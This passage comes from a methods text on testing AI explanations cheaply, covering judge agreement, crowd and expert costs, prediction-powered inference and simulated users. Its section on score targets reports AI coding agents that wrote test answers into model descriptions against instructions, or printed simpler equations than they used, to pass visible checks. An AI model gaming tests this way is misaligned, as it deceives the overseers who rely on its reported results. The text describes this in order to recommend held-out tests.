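High agreement can be a sign of shared mistakes. Suppose a person and an automatic judge each decide whether explanations are true or false, and each is right 80% of the time. If their mistakes were independent, they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2, or 68% of cases. If they agree on 90%, they must both be wrong on 15% of all cases, so three quarters of each one's mistakes are shared. An evaluator who saw only the 90% agreement would probably overestimate the judge's accuracy.

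Comparing two LLM judges has the same weakness, possibly to a greater degree, because they may have learned from much of the same text. In Paulo and Belrose's study, Claude's scores correlated more closely with those of another language model, QwQ 32B, than with people's (0.91 against 0.84). Some of this gap arises because people did fewer trials, so it is not clear evidence that the two models share mistakes.

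This problem affects description scores less, because the researcher can compare each prediction with the latent's real activation. But if the test texts mention no city except Paris, a person and a judge will both predict the "Paris" latent's activations well from the false description "cities", and adding more raters will not expose the error.

To test whether an automatic judge can recognise faithful explanations, a researcher needs cases where an experiment or a toy environment has already established the correct answer. These cases should include false explanations that sound convincing and true ones that sound odd. The researcher can then score human raters and the automatic judge separately against the known answers and count how often both are wrong on the same case.

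## Choosing and combining tests on a fixed budget

An evaluator with a fixed budget has to decide how many explanations people will judge and how many a computer will. The choice depends on what each judgement costs and on how well a few human judgements can correct many automatic ones.

### What the tests cost

The cost of asking people depends mainly on how many judgements each explanation needs. In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to check descriptions of neurons in image classifiers. Workers saw a description and 15 images, and selected the images that matched it. The researchers calculated the correlation between these selections and the neuron's activations. Each batch of 15 images cost $0.06, so having three workers check every image in the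 dataset would have cost about $600 per description.

They reduced this to $0.72 by showing 90 images to two workers each. A random sample of 90 would usually miss a rare concept, so they favoured images on which the neuron was active and SigLIP, a cheap image model, detected the concept. They then gave these images less weight in the calculation to correct for choosing them more often.

Workers were wrong about 13% of the time, which matters a lot for rare concepts. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, a worker with that error rate will find about 9 of them but also wrongly select about 129 others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined the workers' answers with an estimate of how likely each image was to contain the concept. In a pilot study, the resulting correlations were off by about 12% to 16% on average. The full study of 1,000 descriptions cost $720.

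Specialists cost much more per judgement than crowd workers. In *ExCritique*, Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque (2026) paid people with machine learning experience $25 an hour to look for problems in AI-generated explanations. These participants inspected about six examples in ten minutes, so one person's opinion of one explanation cost roughly $0.70. The crowd workers made 180 small judgements for $0.72.

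Prices for scoring by a language model are harder to find but easy to estimate. If a judge reads 3,000 tokens per explanation at an assumed price of $1 per million tokens, each score costs 0.3 cents, and 10,000 scores cost $30. An AI agent that runs its own experiments costs far more. Oikarinen and colleagues paid about $65 for an agent based on GPT-4o to describe 100 neurons in one model, and about $116 for 100 neurons in another. That is $0.65 to $1.16 per description, about as much as the crowd cost, although the agent was writing descriptions rather than scoring them.

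The table compares the three kinds of test. The delays are rough estimates.

| | Tests with people | Toy environments | Automatic tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost per explanation | About $0.70 for a crowd's check of one description (2025) or one specialist's opinion (2026) | Almost nothing once the environment exists, but building it is expensive | About 0.3 cents for one reading by a language model (assumed price) |
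| Delay | Days for an online crowd, months for busy experts | Weeks to build, minutes to hours to run | Minutes to hours |
| Repeatability | Different raters may give different results | High, though results can vary between training runs | High if the judge, texts and settings stay the same |
| Coverage | Usually hundreds of explanations | Any explanation of the toy model, but none of a real one | Every explanation |
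| Question answered | Do people find the explanation clear, or do better with it? | Does the method find the right explanation when the researcher knows it? | Does the explanation pass one particular check? |

### How rarely researchers test explanations on people

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched the Scopus database for papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. They found 18,254, excluding reviews, workshop papers and papers not in English. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human experiment", "user evaluation" or "user feedback". The researchers read those 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested an explanation method on people.

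The true share of papers that tested their methods on people is almost certainly higher than 0.7%, because nobody read the other 18,001 papers and the search terms left out "user study", one of the most common names for this kind of test. If 5% of the unread papers tested their methods on people, the share would be 5.6%. Suh and colleagues point out that the share would still be only 7% if their figure were ten times too low. They also cite a 2023 survey by Nauta and colleagues, who reviewed 300 papers from leading AI conferences and found that one in five evaluated explanations with users. The survey is a better guide to research at those conferences, while 0.7% is best read as a minimum for the whole field.

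Some of the 128 studies were also weak. Thirteen did not report how many people took part, and others had only two or three experts. Many tested little more than whether participants found the method explainable, or compared it with an obviously bad alternative.

### Why practitioners rely on automatic scores

Before building their tool for inspecting explanations, Hossain and colleagues interviewed nine AI researchers and practitioners. All nine said automatic scores were becoming a popular way to judge explanations or similar text. The five who worked at large technology companies said automatic judges were almost always the default, because they needed results quickly and collecting human judgements was often infeasible. This evidence is limited because the sample was small and three of the nine had experience only with related tasks, such as evaluating translations.

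Participants also found the scores hard to interpret and verify. One wanted every score to come with an explanation of how the system produced it. Another trusted a score when it matched their own judgement, although people and automatic judges can make the same mistakes.

One of the paper's examples shows why someone has to check how a score was produced. A model wrongly said that a shirt was white, and its explanation scored almost zero for how well it supported that answer over the alternatives. But the scoring procedure first removes the possible answers from the explanation, so it had deleted the colour words. The explanation was bad, but a correct explanation that relied on the colour could have received the same score.

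Another score measures how many relevant objects an explanation mentions. An explanation that mentioned a cow and a sheep received full marks even though it got the relationship between them wrong.

Hossain and colleagues tested their tool with 16 people, who found an average of 2.4 possible problems in ten minutes with it, compared with 1.7 in a spreadsheet-style display (*p* = 0.04). Nobody checked independently whether these were real problems. At either rate, inspecting thousands of explanations would take weeks. One professor the researchers interviewed has people judge a small subset and compares their judgments with the automatic scores on the full dataset. With a little more arithmetic, that comparison can also be used to correct the automatic scores.

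### Correcting 10,000 scores with 200 ratings

Suppose an automatic score passes 70% of 10,000 explanations, and the evaluator wants to know what percentage people would pass. People rate a random 200 and pass 62%. The score passes 70% of the same 200 and agrees with the people on 85% of them. From these figures, the evaluator can work out all four combinations:

| | People pass | People fail |
|---|---|---|
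| Score passes | 117 | 23 |
| Score fails | 7 | 53 |

On the 200, the score is 8 points too generous. The corrected estimate adds the average difference to the score's result on the large sample:

estimate = 0.70 + (0.62 − 0.70) = 0.62

This matches the result from the ratings alone because the score happened to pass 70% of both samples. If it had passed 73% of the 200, that would suggest the 200 were slightly better than average, and the corrected estimate would be 59%.

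The gain is in precision. For each rated explanation, let the difference be the person's verdict minus the score's, with a pass counting as 1 and a fail as 0. The difference is −1 in 23 cases, 1 in 7 cases and 0 in the other 170. Its variance is the average square minus the square of the average, 0.15 − 0.08², or 0.1436. The variance of the score itself is 0.7 × 0.3, or 0.21. Treating the two samples as independent, which is close enough when 200 is only 2% of 10,000,

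standard error = √(0.1436/200 + 0.21/10,000) = 0.027

The standard error for the ratings alone would be √(0.62 × 0.38/200), or 0.034, so the correction reduces it from 3.4 percentage points to 2.7. The evaluator would need 0.2356/0.000739, or about 319 ratings, to get the same precision from ratings alone.

Using only the automatic score would have been worse than either. Its standard error is 0.5 points, so its 95% confidence interval would run from about 69% to 71% and miss the answer by 8 points.

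At $0.70 per rating, the correction saves about $83, and scoring all 10,000 explanations costs about $30 at the assumed price. This saving is small, but it would be nearly $600 if each rating took $5 of an expert's time.

This method is called prediction-powered inference, and Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced it in 2023. It depends on several assumptions:

- The 200 are a random sample of the 10,000. If the evaluator picks explanations that look suspicious, the 8-point correction will not apply to the rest.
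- The evaluator fixes the number of ratings in advance. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) warns that ordinary confidence intervals generally lose their guarantee if the decision to stop depends on the results so far. As *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes, most work on the method also assumes that earlier results do not influence which items people judge.
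- The score is the same for all 10,000, and nobody adjusted it to fit the 200 ratings.
- The ratings are independent, which they may not be if a few people rate many explanations each.
- People's judgement is what the evaluator wants to estimate. However precise the result is, it does not measure faithfulness.

The correction also applies only to the average. Roughly 1,150 of the 7,000 explanations that passed the score (about 23 in every 140) would fail with people, but the calculation does not show which ones, or whether one explanation method produced most of them.

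A poor score can make the estimate less precise than using the human ratings alone. In this example, that would happen if the score agreed with people on less than about 76% of explanations. *Human-Residual Steering* (2026) tested a language model's uncorrected judgements on two related rating tasks. Using these judgements increased the effective number of human ratings by 2% on one task but reduced it by 40% on the other.

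To guard against this, the evaluator can multiply the score by a number λ wherever it appears. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the general formula, which for this example becomes

estimate = λ × 0.70 + (0.62 − λ × 0.70)

Setting λ = 0 ignores the score, and λ = 1 applies the full correction. Any value chosen in advance gives an unbiased estimate, even if the score is biased. Here the best value is about 0.7, which lowers the standard error to 2.5 points, so 200 ratings give the same precision as about 365 ratings without the score.

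*Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends using the scores to divide the human sample into groups before trying anything more complicated. For example, people could rate 140 randomly chosen explanations that passed the score and 60 randomly chosen ones that failed. With the results in the table, the estimate is 0.7 × 117/140 + 0.3 × 7/60, or 62%, again with a standard error of about 2.5 points. This method needs no λ and little extra work, so it is probably the best place to start.

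Another approach is to split the checking between people and a model. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, a 2025 paper on tests of neuron descriptions, suggests having people check whether a description fits the few inputs that activate the neuron strongly. A model can then check whether other inputs that match the description also activate the neuron.

### Screening explanations with simulated users

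Studies of how people use explanations can usually include only a few methods. Chen, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation*, propose choosing these methods with models trained as simulated users. The procedure has three steps:

1. Generate examples of what participants would see, such as an input and its explanation, each with the correct answer to the study's question.
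2. Train a separate simulated user for each explanation method, and one without explanations.
3. Compare their accuracy on new examples.

If a simulated user does no better with an explanation than without it, the explanation probably adds little information for that task.

Chen and colleagues compared simulated users with people on three tasks. For the first, they used Hase and Bansal's results on predicting a model's output. In the second, participants judged whether making a piece of furniture longer would raise a model's predicted price. In the third, they judged whether someone had filled in missing values in a model's training data with the average. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. SHAP is an attribution method based on Shapley values. A GAM adds up a separate curve for each feature, so its explanation shows what each feature contributed.

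| Task | Explanation | Simulated users | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the output | None | 88.7 | 70.7 |
| | Anchor | 93.7 | 75.8 |
| | LIME | 100 | 81.9 |
| Effect of a longer item | None | 60.3 | 48.6 |
| | SHAP | 64.9 | 41.4 |
| | GAM | 63.5 | 45.7 |
| | LIME | 99.7 | 69.4 |
| Missing values | None | 67.3 | 40.7 |
| | LIME | 75.9 | 48.0 |
| | GAM | 100 | 64.4 |
| | SHAP | 100 | 67.4 |

On the two newer tasks, the methods that gave simulated users large gains also helped people. Small gains were less reliable. SHAP raised simulated users' accuracy by almost 5 points on the furniture task, but people who saw its explanations did slightly worse than people who saw none. LIME was the best method for one of these tasks and of little use for the other, so a researcher has to repeat the screening for each new task.

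The simulated users' accuracy does not predict how well people will do. With LIME, simulated users were almost perfect on the furniture task, while people were right only 69.4% of the time. The simulated users in the table had trained on up to 1,000 examples, compared with 15 for people on the newer tasks. Simulated users also do not get tired, get confused by a chart, or tend to trust an AI too much.

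Screening can also reject a useful explanation. A simulated user may find a pattern in the raw data that people would notice only with an explanation, so the explanation seems to add nothing. Dropping methods that do badly in screening therefore makes sense only when there are too many to test with people.

Chen and colleagues paid each participant $2.50 and assigned 20 people to each condition, so each condition cost $50. Screening ten methods and testing only the best two with people would save $400 at those 2022 prices, and much more if the participants had to be doctors or fraud analysts.

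Oikarinen and colleagues used an automatic score in a similar way. They scored a larger set of methods for describing neurons, then paid people to rate only five that produced simple descriptions. The method with the best automatic score also got the best ratings from people on both models. Its descriptions came from SigLIP, the same model that produced the scores, which could have unfairly favored it in the screening, but it still came first when the researchers combined people's answers without SigLIP's estimates.

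### When the score becomes a target

Once researchers start training a model to get a high explanation score, the score may stop measuring what it used to, a problem known as Goodhart's law. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, looked for this problem in a public ranking of systems that answer questions and list the sentences supporting each answer. Systems were scored on how well their answers and supporting sentences matched ones that people had chosen in advance. They had 75 people rate the output of ten of the ranked systems and five artificial ones. Among earlier submissions, systems with higher scores tended to get better ratings, but this relationship weakened over time and sometimes reversed.

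Goodhart's law predicts this fall in correlation, but ten systems spread over several years are not much evidence for it. The correlation might also have fallen because later systems were closer in quality.

Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide a clearer case in *AGENTIC-IMODELS* because they kept most of their tests hidden. They had AI coding agents design new kinds of models for tables of data. The agents tried to improve both how accurately a model predicted and how well GPT-4o could answer questions about its behaviour from a printed description. For instance, a model might print the equation *y* = 2.98*x*<sub>0</sub> + 1.97*x*<sub>1</sub> + 0.03*x*<sub>2</sub> + 0.01. GPT-4o has to work out what the model predicts when *x*<sub>0</sub> is 2 and the others are 0, which is 5.97. This is a simulation test with a language model in place of a person.

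Singh and colleagues wrote 200 such tests, randomly chose 43 for the agents to work with, and held out the other 157 until the end. The instructions told the agents not to write the answers into the descriptions, but some of the models they produced included them anyway. These models scored well on the 43 tests and much worse on the other 157. On the 43 tests alone, they would have looked like some of the most interpretable models.

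Many of the other models had also improved on the held-out tests. One passed 71% of them and was nearly as accurate as the best existing model, which passed only 17%. Singh and colleagues report a correlation of 0.65 between the two sets of tests after excluding models that did much worse on the held-out set. That figure overstates how far the 43 tests could be trusted, because it leaves out the models for which those tests were misleading.

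Held-out tests of the same kind cannot catch every shortcut. Some models printed a simple straight-line equation but used a more complicated curve to make predictions. If the line and the curve give similar answers on most questions, GPT-4o will pass both sets of tests even though the description is not quite true. To find this error, an evaluator would need to choose inputs where the two differ most. No people took part, so it is also unclear whether people would find the models easier to understand.

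Anyone who optimises an explanation score should therefore keep a set of tests that neither the developers nor their agents can see, and use it rarely, because it becomes a little more like the development set each time they use it to choose between versions. Singh and colleagues suggest giving agents access to the tests only through an interface that hides the questions and answers. Collecting new human ratings after the optimisation would also help, because the score may no longer agree with people's ratings.

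### Starting from the claim

The cheapest adequate test depends on what the evaluator wants to say about the explanation. A good procedure is:

1. Write down the claim in one sentence, including the model, the people or agents who will use the explanation, and the result that would show the claim is false.
2. Find the closest claim in the table below and start with the test beside it.
3. If the test uses an automatic score, check whether anyone has validated it on similar explanations, for the same purpose. If not, spend part of the budget on doing so.
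4. Calculate how large a difference the study could detect. If the budget is too small, narrow the claim or use a cheaper test that answers the same question.
5. If anyone will use the results to improve the explanations, set aside some tests before they start.

| Claim | Cheapest adequate test |
|---|---|
| Readers find one wording clearer than another | A blind rating study with the intended readers |
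| People would accept most of these 10,000 explanations | An automatic score, with human ratings of a random sample to correct it |
| This description says when a latent is active | A description score that includes texts which fit the description but may not activate the latent |
| This edit to the prompt would change the model's answer | Make the edit and collect repeated answers |
| This component does the job that a circuit hypothesis gives it | Swap activations and check the effect on individual examples |
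| This method can find the right explanation | A toy environment with an answer key measured on the trained model |
| This explanation helps people predict the model | A simulation test with a group that sees no explanation |
| This explanation improves decisions at work | An application study in which everyone sees the AI's output and only some see the explanation |

The cheapest way to test whether the parameter names caused Gemma's mistake with `randomNum` is to rename them and collect 30 new answers. This requires no raters and gives stronger evidence than a thousand ratings would. Renaming the parameters is not enough to test whether this explanation helps programmers predict Gemma's other mistakes, so the evaluator needs a simulation test for that claim.

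The fourth step matters most for studies with experts. Suppose the software company from the earlier example has only 20 programmers per group instead of 73. If each makes 50 decisions, the study could reliably detect a rise in accuracy from 76% to about 85%, but would probably miss a rise to 81%. If a 5-point rise would be worth having, the company should recruit more programmers or collect decisions over a longer period. Otherwise, it could spend the money on a simulation test and claim only that the highlighting helps programmers predict the AI's labels.
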